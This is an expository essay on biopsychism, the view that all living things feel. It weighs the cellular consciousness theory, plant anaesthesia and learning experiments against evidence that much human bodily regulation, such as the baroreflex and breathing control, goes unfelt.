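In *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), the philosopher Evan Thompson takes the word "biopsychism" from the German biologist Ernst Haeckel, who in 1892 distinguished three views of how far feeling extends. Panpsychism attributes pleasure and pain to all matter. Biopsychism attributes feeling to all organisms but not to all matter. Zoopsychism, in Haeckel's version, reserves "real soul-life" for the higher animals, though Thompson uses the word for the view that animals are the only organisms that feel. Haeckel preferred panpsychism.

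Panpsychism is of little use to a homeostatic theorist, because if the brass and plastic in a thermostat already feel something, regulation doesn't explain why they feel. Biopsychism fits the theory better, because every organism regulates itself. But a biopsychist who wants to deny that thermostats feel still has to add the restriction that a regulator must be alive.

### The conscious cell

The biologist Lynn Margulis had no doubt that bacteria are conscious. In *What is Life?* (1995), she and Dorion Sagan wrote that "every autopoietic cell is conscious", meaning every cell that produces itself. They defined consciousness, in its simplest sense, as awareness of the outside world. Thompson replies that "awareness" here could mean either responding to things differently or feeling. Bacteria clearly respond differently to sugar and to poison, but that doesn't show whether they feel anything.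 If Margulis and Sagan mean that bacteria feel, they assert it without argument.

The Cellular Basis of Consciousness (CBC), a theory from the psychologist Arthur Reber and the plant cell biologist František Baluška, holds that life and feeling began together and always occur together. In *The CBC theory and its entailments*, Reber, Miller and colleagues point out that bacteria learn, remember, navigate, anticipate events and form colonies in which some cells take risks that help others. Thompson reports that Reber and Baluška think behaviour without feeling could only be fixed and reflex-like. They argue that such behaviour would not have kept the earliest cells alive in a changing environment, so those cells must have felt.

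The argument's weak point is the claim that flexible behaviour needs feeling. *E. coli* adapts to very different concentrations of food, but it does so through a kind of feedback loop that a factory pressure controller could also use. Reber and Baluška would presumably reply that real flexibility involves more, such as learning, but they would then need to show that a cell can't learn by chemistry alone.

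Reber and colleagues also find it improbable that bacteria evolved learning, perception and colony-building one at a time, through separate genetic changes. They think it simpler to suppose that the first cells were sentient. But even sentient bacteria would still have had to evolve receptors to detect aspartate, enzymes to store a memory of it and motors to swim towards it.

Reber and colleagues' best argument is from continuity. If birds, say, were the first animals to feel, we would have to explain how feeling arose in them when their ancestors were "dumb as rocks". Reber and colleagues call this the emergentist's dilemma, and they admit that they face a version of it, since they must explain how the first cell came to feel when the chemicals it came from did not. Their theory places the beginning of feeling at the origin of life instead of somewhere in animal evolution. That may be a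 better place for it, but the change from not feeling to feeling is no smaller. A philosopher impressed by continuity also has no obvious reason to stop at the cell. Chalmers, for example, argued from dogs down to thermostats.

Thompson lists three parts of a cell that Baluška and Reber think might produce feeling: electrically excitable membranes, the cytoskeleton (the protein filaments that give a cell its shape), and certain proteins with fivefold symmetry. In *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*, Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021) describe the outer membrane as a "nanobrain" because it is full of sensors, ion channels and pumps. They say complex cells have a second nanobrain, made up of the surface of the nucleus and the structures that organise the cell's microtubules. These parts do help cells to sense and respond, but treating them as the basis of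 feeling assumes that a cell's sensing *is* feeling. Thompson suspects that this assumption is only a "brute postulate".

Reber and colleagues deliberately use "sentience", "cognition" and "consciousness" as loose synonyms, so evidence that bacteria remember and decide becomes, automatically, evidence that they feel. This makes it easy to miss the assumption that responding to value involves feeling it. A reader who distinguishes the two will accept most of Reber and colleagues' biological claims but still want an explanation of why the cell would feel anything.

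Ristau (2016), in *Beginnings*, discusses an earlier version of the theory, which limited sentience to organisms that move themselves, and finds no convincing argument for this limit. Reber and colleagues now count plants as conscious. They also raise an overgeneration objection against integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how far the parts of a system work as a whole. They argue that, on this theory, shaking a pile of sand in a beaker would make it sentient, because the grains interact as they sort themselves by size. So they too think that a theory can be wrong because it attributes feeling to the wrong things, although they don't count bacteria among those things.

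### Lane on membrane potential

Nick Lane, a biochemist at University College London, makes a more specific suggestion in his book *Transformer* (2022). A bacterium pumps protons out through its membrane, which leaves the inside negatively charged by roughly 150 millivolts. This sounds small, but the membrane is only about 5 nanometres thick, so the electric field across it is

0.15 V ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁹ m) = 30 million volts per metre

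which Lane compares to a bolt of lightning. The cell uses the charge to make ATP, the molecule that powers much of its chemistry, and to help turn its flagella. If food runs out, a poison blocks its metabolism or the membrane springs a leak, the voltage changes. The membrane potential is therefore an integrated readout of how the whole cell is doing, and Lane suggests that feeling may have begun with the electromagnetic fields that such charges generate.

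This would help the simplest homeostatic theory, which wrongly implied that the arrival of food is bad for a bacterium because it disturbs the signal that controls tumbling. The membrane potential is a more sensible candidate for valence because the cell's survival depends on it and it combines many influences in one quantity.

But a good readout of a system's condition need not be felt. The voltage of a car battery drops when the battery is old, when the weather is cold and when someone has left the headlights on, so it too sums up several conditions that affect whether the car will start. Lane could reply that a car, unlike a cell, doesn't depend on its voltage to keep itself in existence. That reply is harder to make about mitochondria, the parts of animal and plant cells that release energy from food. They descend from bacteria and maintain a voltage like a cell's across their inner membranes.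 A single human cell can contain hundreds of them, so if the voltage were enough for feeling, one cell could contain hundreds of feeling things.

Baluška and colleagues accept something close to this. They expect a multicellular organism to have several levels of consciousness, from organelles through cells, tissues and organs to the whole. They explain our ignorance of the lower levels as an evolutionary safeguard, because an animal aware of all its cells couldn't act as one animal. Thompson compares a related proposal by Reber and Baluška to Leibniz's remark that we hear the roar of the sea without noticing the individual waves. The comparison illustrates how a whole could depend on parts it doesn't notice, but not how trillions of separate feelings would combine into one. Thompson counts this among the big challenges for biopsychism.

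### Thompson's argument from life to feeling

Thompson's own approach is enactivism, which explains the mind by starting from how living things produce and maintain themselves. He asks whether this view of life implies that all life feels, and reconstructs the argument that a biopsychist would need. In plainer words than his, it runs:

1. Suppose that a system's processes sustain one another and would run down without the whole, and that it regulates itself in relation to its viability limits. Such a system responds to events as good or bad for it. (Enactivists call this sense-making.)
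2. A self-producing cell that regulates itself in this way is alive, and is the simplest molecular example of such a system.
3. Sense-making implies motivation, which arises from feeling attracted and repelled, and affect, the positive and negative valence that goes with it.
4. So sense-making requires motivation and affect.
5. So any self-producing, self-regulating cell feels, and so does any other system of the kind described in step 1.

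Steps 1 and 2 are working principles of the enactive approach. The requirement that the system regulate itself excludes some artificial chemical systems that fit the original definition of autopoiesis simply because they have a membrane that catalyses its own production. These systems have no metabolism and don't respond when conditions get worse. *E. coli* responds in many ways, so it meets the stricter description.

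The trouble is in step 3. Thompson grants that a bacterium is an agent with purposes, and that when we act with a purpose we feel drawn to some things and repelled by others, but he asks why purposive behaviour should always come with such feelings. The connection doesn't seem to hold by definition, the way bachelors are unmarried by definition, because one can describe without contradiction an organism that seeks what is good for it and feels nothing. Francisco Varela, who helped to create the theory of autopoiesis, described something like this in a conversation with the Dalai Lama in 1987. He said that an amoeba distinguishes between what it likes and what it doesn't and is in that sense sentient, but has no consciousness of pain or pleasure.

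The other possible answer is an inference to the best explanation, which would support the claim that bacteria feel if we needed feeling to explain what they do. But the chemistry of chemotaxis, which involves receptors, phosphate groups and methyl groups, explains why *E. coli* swims towards aspartate. Adding that aspartate feels good to the bacterium doesn't improve any of the predictions we can make from that chemistry. Woodruff, in *Bacteria and the cellular basis of consciousness*, draws the same conclusion from the genetics of chemotaxis and rejects the cellular theory partly for this reason.

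A biopsychist can answer that this standard is too strict. A sufficiently detailed account of someone's nerves and muscles would also explain why she pulls her hand off a hot stove without mentioning pain, even though the stove hurts her. This reply seems right, so Woodruff's point can't show that bacteria *lack* feeling. But each of us knows from experience that burns hurt, and other people can tell us that theirs do, so we have evidence of human pain before anyone explains why the hand moves. With bacteria, our only evidence is the behaviour and its mechanism.

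Step 5 causes a further problem. The argument relies on a general kind of organisation that, as Thompson notes, immune systems and insect colonies may also have. We don't usually think of either as a feeling individual. If the argument worked, it would bring back one of the counterexamples that biopsychism was supposed to handle. A biopsychist could stop at step 2 and say that only self-producing *cells*, and organisms made of them, feel. But then something more than sense-making must explain why they feel.

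Thompson also considers a different argument, from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that only a living being can recognise life. On his view, a perfect physicist who was not alive would see molecules and reactions but no organism with purposes. We recognise organisms because we know what it is to be one, and for us that includes feeling. Understanding something as alive may therefore already involve treating it as something that feels. Thompson has some sympathy with this, but says that it concerns how we understand life and leaves open the scientific question of whether a bacterium's sensing is pleasant or unpleasant. Even if Jonas is right, we may be attributing feelings to the bacterium that it doesn't have.

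### The case for animals only

Thompson once argued, tentatively, that only animals with nervous systems feel, but he no longer finds his reasons compelling. One was that to feel something an organism must be able to form intentions about it. He now thinks this confuses having a feeling with being able to recognise it as one's own. Another was that feeling involves a kind of self-awareness, which seems to need the nervous system's ability to loop back on the body's own processes. But a swimming bacterium may sense its own movement as well as its surroundings, which would give it at least a simple loop of this type.

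Some supporters of zoopsychism also point to the electrical excitability of neurons, but bacteria, paramecia and plant cells are electrically excitable too. Brains differ in that very many connected neurons fire together and produce large electrical fields, which change between sleep and waking. The dispute is about whether feeling requires this kind of activity.

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose that an animal is conscious if it is capable of *unlimited associative learning*, which roughly means that it can learn to value new and complex combinations of stimuli and build further associations on them. Most vertebrates, some insects, and some molluscs such as octopuses seem to have this ability. However, Ginsburg and Jablonka treat it only as a positive sign, so an organism without it might still feel. Although their test can support the claim that bees feel, it can't rule out feeling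 in bacteria.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith came close to biopsychism in his book *Metazoa* (2020) but decided against it because, in the behaviour of bacteria and the mechanisms behind it, "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson answers that he has no difficulty seeing feeling as part of the picture when he watches films of bacteria. Margulis once showed him her films, which he says changed how he saw life. Two careful philosophers got opposite impressions from the same organisms, which suggests that their impressions are weak evidence.

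Thompson says that both sides face a circularity like the one Birch described, because nobody can test a theory of feeling without already knowing which organisms feel. He still thinks biopsychists can legitimately *assume* that sense-making involves feeling, provided that the assumption leads to new models and experiments that improve our understanding of life. Such results would count in the assumption's favour. Plant research is a good place to apply this standard, because Baluška and others have spent years doing experiments with such ideas in mind.

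### Plants under anaesthetic

Anaesthetics make people unconscious, and they also stop plants from moving. Charles Darwin saw this with chloroform and ether in the Venus flytrap and the sundew, a plant that catches insects on sticky tentacles. The physiologist Claude Bernard saw it in *Mimosa*, whose leaves fold when touched. *Touch, light, wounding*, a 2024 review of this research, reports that the movements return within minutes once the anaesthetic is gone.

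Yokawa, Kagenishi and colleagues (2017) studied the effect more closely in *Anaesthetics stop diverse plant organ movements, affect endocytic vesicle recycling*. They recorded *Mimosa*, peas, flytraps and sundews on camera before, during and after exposure to various anaesthetics. All four kinds of plant stopped moving, whether the movement was a response to touch or spontaneous, like the slow circling of a pea tendril. The team also placed an electrode on flytraps. Touching a trigger hair normally sets off an action potential, a brief electrical pulse like those in nerves, and this makes the trap close. Under ether the pulses disappeared and the trap stayed open.

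Reber and colleagues treat sensitivity to anaesthetics as evidence of feeling. They ask why a species that doesn't feel pain would be sensitive to compounds that block pain, and why a wounded plant would make its own anaesthetics.

Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson (2020), in *Anesthetics and plants*, reply that anaesthetics do much more than block pain. The drugs dissolve easily in fats, which make up much of the cell membrane, so they disturb receptors and ion channels in organisms from bacteria to humans. In animals with brains, this disrupts signals between neurons and causes loss of consciousness, while in a flytrap it disrupts the signals that close the trap. Ethylene, the best-known anaesthetic that plants produce, acts as a hormone throughout a plant's life, including in growth and ageing, and not only when the plant is injured.

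Later experiments mostly support this reply. Scherzer, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Ether anesthetics prevents touch-induced trigger hair calcium-electrical signals excite the Venus flytrap*, found that the trap fails to close under ether because signals from a touched trigger hair no longer excite the rest of the trap. *Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana* lists disrupted germination, wound responses and responses to light among the known effects of anaesthetics on plants, so these drugs do not act only on feeling.

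Lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, is an especially awkward case for the argument from anaesthetics. In animals it works by blocking voltage-gated sodium channels, which plants don't have. Yet *Mimosa* plants stop folding their leaves when they take up lidocaine through their roots, though it has no such effect on flytraps. *Effect of the General Anaesthetic Ketamine on Electrical and Ca2+ Signal Propagation* (2024) concludes that even anaesthetics with well-known targets probably act on other targets too.

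One can put the problem in terms of probability. Let *S* be the hypothesis that plants feel and *E* the finding that ether stops the trap from closing. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of *S* after *E* = odds of *S* before × *P*(*E* | *S*) / *P*(*E* | not *S*)

Action potentials make the trap close, and ether blocks them. So we should expect *E* whether or not the plant feels anything, and the fraction is close to 1. Someone who gave plant feeling odds of 1 to 99 before the experiment should give it about the same odds afterwards. Thompson reaches a similar view. He says anaesthetics would support biopsychism if bacteria lost their responsiveness too and if the drugs always worked *specifically* by targeting sentience. The evidence is now strongly against the drugs working so specifically.

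Baluška and Yokawa, replying in *Anaesthetics and plants* (2021), concede that anaesthetics affect many proteins and molecules, but deny that this is a reason to exclude plants from research on how anaesthetics work. They are right, since flytraps may well be useful for studying how ether blocks electrical signals. By Thompson's standard, this is a modest success for the research programme. But the success concerns electrical signalling, and researchers can use flytraps this way without believing that they feel.

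Baluška has been more cautious in some experimental work than in his theoretical papers. In 2019, he and other researchers found that ether disrupts a flytrap's hormonal response to wounding. Botany One's *Anaesthetic blocks trap closure and wounding response in Venus flytraps* quotes the team as saying, "We do not claim that plants feel pain."

### Can peas learn by association?

Learning might be better evidence of feeling than the closing of a trap, because it is further from a simple reflex. In 2016, Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings can learn to associate a breeze with light, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to associate a sound with food.

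The researchers grew each seedling at the base of a Y-shaped maze, so that it had to grow into one of the two arms. For three days, a small fan blew from one arm, followed by blue light from the same arm for some plants and the opposite arm for others. On the test day, the researchers used the fan without the light, and placed it so that it predicted light in the arm where light had not last appeared. Untrained seedlings all grew towards the last light. But 62% of the seedlings trained with fan and light in the same arm grew towards the fan, and 69% of those trained with them in opposite arms grew away from it, so most seedlings in both groups grew to where the fan predicted light.

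These percentages are impressive only because of the control group. If untrained seedlings always follow the last light, even a few trained ones growing the other way would need explaining. But if they grow left or right more or less at random, 62% and 69% are not far from what chance would produce in a small sample.

Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants, and made sure that whoever scored the results didn't know how each seedling had been trained. He found no sign of learning. His untrained plants grew toward the light's last position much less reliably than Gagliano's had. Gagliano and colleagues replied that this made his set-up unsuitable, because a plant can't learn to associate a breeze with light unless the light itself reliably attracts it. This is a fair criticism, but the original result then depends on a strong baseline response that Markel, trying to follow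 the protocol, couldn't reproduce. Until an independent group reproduces both the baseline response and the learning, it would be unwise to rely much on the finding.

Even a successful replication would not settle whether plants feel. Ginsburg and Jablonka treat open-ended learning about new and complex stimuli as the sign of consciousness, and linking a breeze to a light falls well short of that. Thompson also cites work suggesting that molecular circuits inside a single cell could support associative learning, so a pea might learn this way through ordinary chemistry.

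### The dispute over plant sentience

In 2019 the botanist Lincoln Taiz and colleagues published *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness*. They relied on a survey by Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, who had looked across the animal kingdom for the brain structures and behaviour they considered necessary for consciousness, and found that only vertebrates, arthropods such as insects and crabs, and cephalopods such as octopuses had them. Taiz and colleagues reasoned that if most kinds of animal don't meet these requirements, the chance that plants are conscious is "effectively nil".

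Draguhn and colleagues point out that several brain regions contribute to pain in humans: one locates an injury, others make it hurt, and another adds fear. Plants have no neurons, and as far as anyone knows their electrical signals travel only one way. Draguhn and colleagues also list behaviour that suggests pain in animals, such as learning to avoid harm, keeping away from places where harm occurred, guarding a wound and taking painkillers when they are available. Nobody has shown that plants learn in either of the first two ways. But a rooted plant can't leave a place or rub a sore spot, so it could fail to show most of these behaviours even if it felt pain, which weakens the behavioural argument against plant pain.

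The philosophers Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo defend research into plant sentience and think its critics underestimate both plant behaviour and plant electrical signalling. For example, Calvo and colleagues reported in 2020 that climbing beans move differently when there is a pole nearby to climb. In a 2023 article, *Plant sentience? Between romanticism and denial*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo argued that scientists should investigate plant sentience as rigorously as animal sentience, but they didn't claim to have shown that plants feel. Mallatt, Robinson and colleagues replied in *Plant sentience: The burden of proof* that those who propose that plants are sentient must provide the evidence.

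The positions have changed little since then. In December 2023, Reber and colleagues published their statement of the cellular theory and complained that nobody had given a coherent reason why feeling should need neurons. *Cell consciousness*, a 2024 reply, objects that the theory lacks empirical evidence that all cells are conscious. *Neurobiological emergentism* (2025) holds that single-celled organisms sense but do not feel, and that feeling emerges at a later stage, from nervous systems.

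The critics are right that no experiment so far gives much reason to believe that a plant feels. But calling the likelihood "effectively nil" is too strong. Feinberg and Mallatt chose their criteria by looking at brains, so it is no surprise that brainless organisms fail them. To conclude that plants feel nothing, one must assume that feeling can arise only in something like a brain, which biopsychists deny. The critics can still argue reasonably by induction, since every uncontroversial instance of feeling involves a brain, and shutting down the brain seems to end the feeling. This makes feeling in plants less likely, but how much less depends on how far one can generalise from animals with brains to organisms that never had one, and neither side has a good way to measure that.

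### Does only life feel?

Biopsychism claims that every living thing feels, which leaves open whether some nonliving things feel too. A biopsychist can therefore accept that all bacteria and oak trees feel and still have no answer about a thermostat or a robot that manages its own battery. Thompson notes that Haeckel's contrast with panpsychism makes it natural to read biopsychism as the claim that all *and only* organisms feel, but he sets the "only" aside because it would require a separate examination of artificial systems.

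Reber and colleagues write, "All, but only, living organisms are conscious." They list three requirements for consciousness: a cell membrane that forms a boundary, an apparatus that integrates information across the whole cell, and a memory that the cell can use. "Only living cells meet these requirements," they write, and "Physical systems do not." Closer To Truth's *Reber’s Cellular Basis of Consciousness* reports that Reber also denies that an artificial intelligence could capture a mind, because he does not believe minds are computational.

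The requirements don't obviously exclude machines. A battery-managing robot has a casing, a processor that combines readings from all its sensors, and a memory that affects what it does next. It lacks a *cell* membrane and cell-wide integration, but if the requirements specify cells only to keep robots out, Reber and colleagues are excluding awkward cases by stipulation, as Block criticised Putnam for doing. To avoid this, they need to explain what a fatty membrane contributes to feeling that a casing with sensors could not. So far they have mostly described what membranes do for sensing.

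Other defenders of feeling in simple organisms use a different criterion. *Intelligence, Cognition, and Language of Green Plants* (2016) holds that any network as complex as the one inside a living cell will be conscious, and that an artificial network with the same kind of structure probably would be too. On this view, consciousness depends on organisation, which we happen to find in living things.

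In *Competitive Coherence Generates Qualia in Bacteria and Other Living Systems*, Norris (2021) argues that bacteria have experiences because of how they select which of their parts will be active at any moment. One process favours parts that fit with what the cell was doing before, and it competes with another that favours parts that fit with one another now. Norris illustrated this with a program that has 100 elements, three of them active at a time, and learns a sequence of inputs. He doesn't claim that the program has experiences, because a model of a thing is not the thing itself. But if the source of experience is a pattern of competition among connected elements, the program seems to have that pattern and not merely represent it. Norris says that only systems associated with life show this competition, so he needs to explain what the program lacks.

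| View | Bacteria and plants | Immune system | Thermostats and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| All life feels | admitted | its cells admitted, the whole undecided | undecided |
| All life feels, and only life (Reber and colleagues) | admitted | its cells admitted, the whole undecided | excluded |
| All sense-making systems feel (Thompson's step 5) | admitted | admitted, if it makes sense of its surroundings as a whole | undecided, unless they meet the conditions in step 1 |

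Accepting that all life feels therefore answers only part of the objection. Bacteria are no longer counterexamples, but thermostats still count against the claim that homeostasis alone is enough for feeling. If a homeostatic theorist adds the condition that the regulator be alive, the theory no longer implies that thermostats feel. To deny that they feel, the theorist must also show that feeling requires life.

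## Why does most regulation in the human body go unfelt?

Everyone agrees that humans can feel, and humans can report what they feel, so they offer a way to test the homeostatic claim without first settling whether bacteria or plants have feelings. The unrestricted claim does badly on this test because most regulation in the human body goes unfelt.

### Blood pressure, glucose and acidity

When someone stands up, half a litre or more of blood sinks into the legs and belly, and pressure in the neck arteries drops. The baroreflex corrects this within seconds. It starts with nerve endings in the walls of two arteries, the carotid sinus in the neck and the arch of the aorta above the heart. These endings respond to stretch rather than to pressure itself. *Endovascular Baroreflex Amplification for Resistant Hypertension* describes an experiment in which a plaster cast kept a carotid sinus from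 expanding. Raising the pressure then did not change how often the nerve fired.

*Autonomic dysfunction and hemodynamic management after acute spinal cord injury* describes the rest of the loop. The signals travel to the nucleus tractus solitarius, a group of cells in the lower brainstem. This nucleus excites nerve cells that slow the heart. Through a relay, it inhibits the region that drives the sympathetic nerves, which speed up the heart and narrow the blood vessels. When a person stands, the arteries stretch less, so the nucleus receives fewer signals. The heart speeds up, typically by 10 to 20 beats a minute, the vessels narrow, and blood pressure recovers.

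This loop runs continuously through a living brain. According to *Neurocardiology*, the faster nerve fibres start to fire at about 60 mmHg (millimetres of mercury). Average arterial pressure in a healthy adult is around 90, so signals reach the brainstem with every heartbeat. Yet people don't feel their blood pressure as comfortable or uncomfortable. Many people with high blood pressure have no symptoms for years, so doctors have to measure it. Someone whose pressure drops too far on standing may feel faint, but the faintness comes from too little blood reaching the brain.

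Blood glucose usually stays between about 4 and 8 millimoles per litre. After a meal it rises, and cells in the pancreas release insulin, which makes muscle and fat take up glucose and the liver store it. Between meals, other cells in the pancreas release glucagon, which makes the liver release glucose into the blood. Both kinds of cell sense glucose themselves, so this regulation needs little help from the brain.

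People do feel very low glucose, but only after the body has started to correct it. Verhulst, Fabricius and colleagues (2022), in *Glycaemic thresholds for counterregulatory hormone and symptom responses to hypoglycaemia*, pooled 63 studies in which researchers infused insulin and glucose to lower blood glucose in steps, measuring hormones and recording symptoms at each level. In people without diabetes, glucagon and adrenaline began to rise at a median of 3.8 mmol/l, while symptoms such as sweating and trembling appeared at 3.4. The gap is approximate, because methods varied and the large doses of insulin may have affected the results. Much of what people notice is the stress response rather than the low glucose itself. *Glucose as fuel for HPA axis regulation* describes nervousness and anxiety as the precursors to noticing that glucose is falling.

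The acidity of the blood stays within narrower limits, between about pH 7.35 and 7.45. Carbon dioxide from the body's cells combines with water to form an acid, and bicarbonate in the blood buffers it. The standard equation is

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀([HCO₃⁻] / (0.03 × *P*CO₂))

where [HCO₃⁻] is the concentration of bicarbonate in mmol/l and *P*CO₂ is the pressure of carbon dioxide in mmHg. With typical values of 24 and 40, the pH is 7.40. The kidneys adjust bicarbonate over hours and days, and nobody feels them do it. The lungs adjust carbon dioxide within minutes, and this is the part of the system that people sometimes feel.

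### When breathing becomes a feeling

Breathing is automatic most of the time. As *fMRI studies evaluating central respiratory control in humans* explains, a rise in carbon dioxide or acidity stimulates chemoreceptors (chemical sensors) in the brainstem, which increase the drive to breathe. A sleeping person breathes out the right amount of carbon dioxide all night. But if someone holds their breath, or their breathing can't keep up for some other reason, they start to feel an urge to breathe that researchers call air hunger, and it soon becomes very unpleasant.

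People once thought that air hunger came from the breathing muscles, partly because paralysed volunteers could tolerate long pauses in breathing. Banzett, Lansing and colleagues (1990), in *Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans*, tested this idea by completely paralysing four healthy volunteers without sedating them. A machine ventilated the volunteers at a fixed rate and depth while the researchers secretly changed the carbon dioxide in the gas. The volunteers rated their discomfort every 45 seconds. They felt little or no air hunger at a median carbon dioxide pressure of 35 mmHg, and all four reported severe air hunger at 44 mmHg. They had given the same ratings at nearly the same pressures before they were paralysed.

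These figures are a problem for the simplest homeostatic theory, which makes valence depend on movement towards or away from a set point. If the set point is 40 mmHg, then 35 is slightly further from it than 44, but only 44 felt terrible. Air hunger also continues when carbon dioxide settles at a high level, although the distance from the set point has stopped changing and the theory gives a valence of zero. A carbon dioxide pressure of 44 mmHg is also only a small deviation, since with bicarbonate at 24 mmol/L it gives a pH of 7.36, which is within the normal range.

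A defender can reply that the theory uses the wrong variable, and that what matters is the gap between the breathing the brainstem signals for and the breathing the lungs get. According to *Physiology of nitrogen*, air hunger occurs when a person's actual breathing seems to fall short of the breathing required, for example to control the gases in the blood. *Methods and Applications in Respiratory Physiology* adds that expanding the lungs reduces air hunger, even when a machine does it. This account fits the paralysed volunteers well, because the machine gave them no more air however much their brainstems signalled for.

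### Separating the urge from the response

The paralysis experiment shows that air hunger doesn't require breathing movements. But air hunger may still depend on other parts of the automatic response, since the volunteers' brainstems were presumably still sending signals to the paralyzed muscles.

*Self-control of level of mechanical ventilation to minimize CO2 induced air hunger* (1996) compared how much people breathe spontaneously with how much ventilation they need to relieve air hunger. Six healthy adults had their carbon dioxide raised to 46 mmHg. They first breathed spontaneously, then controlled a ventilator to minimize their air hunger. Their spontaneous breathing was 17% greater than the amount they needed to relieve the feeling. If automatic breathing existed to reduce discomfort, it should not have exceeded that amount. However, the paper points out that mechanical ventilation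 may itself give some extra relief, in which case the two amounts are not quite comparable.

People with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, have little or no automatic response to carbon dioxide. Shea, Andres and colleagues (1993), in *Respiratory sensations in subjects who lack a ventilatory response to CO2*, studied five patients aged 8 to 17. The patients reported no discomfort when they inhaled carbon dioxide or held their breath for as long as they could, which was much longer than healthy children of the same age could. But the three who exercised hard increased their breathing nearly as much as healthy children did, and felt something like shortness of breath.

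Shea and colleagues offered two explanations for why these patients don't feel air hunger. Air hunger might come from chemoreceptor signals that reach the forebrain without passing through the brainstem's breathing centres, and these patients might lack those signals. Or it might come from a copy of the breathing centres' commands, which in these patients don't increase when carbon dioxide rises. Harper, Macey and colleagues (2005) note in *Hypercapnic exposure in congenital central hypoventilation syndrome reveals CNS respiratory control mechanisms* that such patients still wake from sleep when carbon dioxide is high, which suggests that the chemoreceptor signals do get through. This favours the second explanation, though waking may depend on a different pathway. Their waking also suggests that a signal about carbon dioxide can wake someone without being felt as a need for air.

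Stimulating the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, can suppress both breathing and the urge to breathe. Harmata, Rhone and colleagues (2023), in *Failure to breathe persists without air hunger or alarm following amygdala seizures*, studied 20 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In three of them, stimulating particular sites in the amygdala stopped their breathing, which did not resume for at least 20 seconds after the current was turned off. One patient's pauses lasted 63 seconds on average. None of the three knew that their breathing had changed or reported any urge to breathe. One could breathe when told to, so the muscles and airway were working, but then stopped again.

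Damage to the insula, a region of cortex that processes signals from inside the body, seems to affect the feeling more selectively. Chapman, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *Blunted perception of breathlessness in three cases of low grade insular-glioma*, gave carbon dioxide to three patients with tumours there while holding their breathing at its resting level. Once air hunger began, healthy people's ratings of it rose by 11% of the scale for each extra mmHg of carbon dioxide, while the patients' rose by 2.8%. One patient, who reported no air hunger at all, said afterwards that his breathing was not right, "but it did not bother me at all". He seems to have noticed the change without finding it unpleasant. But there were only three patients, and because the researchers fixed their breathing, the study doesn't show whether their automatic response was normal.

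### What continues under anaesthesia

One of the epilepsy patients also provides a case of the response without the urge. Harmata and colleagues stimulated his amygdala during an operation, when he was under general anaesthesia but breathing for himself. Stimulation on the right side stopped his breathing and carbon dioxide built up. When the current went off, he breathed faster and deeper than before, and his breathing was back to normal within 30 seconds. The loop had detected an error and corrected it in someone who presumably felt nothing. (On the left side, the stimulation also disabled the loop, and he breathed too little for more than 15 minutes despite high carbon dioxide.)

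Anaesthesia weakens many of the body's regulatory loops. Common anaesthetics such as propofol and sevoflurane blunt the baroreflex, which is one reason blood pressure often falls at the start of an operation. They also reduce the response to carbon dioxide, and opioids reduce it further. An awake body starts to correct its core temperature after a change of a few tenths of a degree, but under anaesthesia the temperature may drift by several degrees before the body responds. Other regulation depends less on the brain. The pancreas still releases insulin and glucagon, the kidneys adjust the blood, and each cell controls its own acidity and water content.

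The strength of a regulatory loop can't be all that determines whether it is felt, because the baroreflex works at full strength in someone who is awake and is still not felt. Weaker regulation may nevertheless be why feeling disappears under anaesthesia, as a homeostatic theorist might suggest. A better reason for caution about evidence from anaesthesia is that anaesthetics also block memory. A patient who remembers nothing probably felt nothing, but the lack of a memory doesn't prove it.

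### Immune signals in the brain

Research on immunity shows that a great deal of information about the body's regulation reaches the higher parts of the brain, which may cast doubt on the idea that regulation goes unfelt because this information never gets there. In *Remembering immunity*, Koren, Krot and colleagues (2020) used mice engineered so that a drug could permanently tag whichever neurons were active at the time. They gave the mice a chemical that inflames the colon, and two days later tagged the active neurons in the insula. The tag included a receptor that let the researchers reactivate those neurons with a second drug.

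Four weeks later, when the colon had recovered, the researchers reactivated the insular neurons they had tagged during the inflammation. White blood cells and the inflammatory proteins TNF and interleukin-6 increased in the lining of the colon, although nothing had irritated it again. The researchers found no such change in the blood or nearby lymph nodes. Reactivating neurons tagged before the inflammation or after recovery did not have this effect, and neither did activating about twice as many insular neurons regardless of their history. The insula therefore seems to hold fairly specific information about a past immune response.

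Koren and Rolls (2022), in *Immunoception*, proposed the name "immunoception" for the brain's monitoring and control of immunity. They cite a study of arthritis patients in which a drug that blocks TNF changed brain activity before the patients' condition improved. The brain may have registered a change that the patients did not feel, or, as *Cortical circuits linking peripheral inflammation to affective states* allows, the insula may have been responding to a change in pain. In the mouse study, the researchers measured inflammation but not how the mice felt, so the mice with reactivated neurons may have felt ill. These studies show that the brain registers immune states in detail, but not how much of this is felt. The baroreflex is still the clearer example of a signal that reaches the brain and goes unfelt.

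### LeDoux on visceral circuits

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux thinks one can describe the brain's control of the internal organs without mentioning feeling. Lundh (2026) reviews LeDoux's 2023 book in a paper of the same name, *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*. The book's chapter on "viscerology" describes circuits in the hypothalamus, brainstem and limbic forebrain that exchange signals with the organs and control them. Lundh observes that Damasio describes much the same interactions, but that LeDoux doesn't use words such as "hunger" or "thirst" for them.

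On LeDoux's view, a nervous system gives an animal fast and flexible control, but experience arises only in some animals, when the brain re-represents its own lower-level states at a higher level. This easily explains why we don't feel the baroreflex, a visceral circuit whose activity the brain doesn't re-represent in the right way. It also rules out feeling in bacteria and plants, which have no brains.

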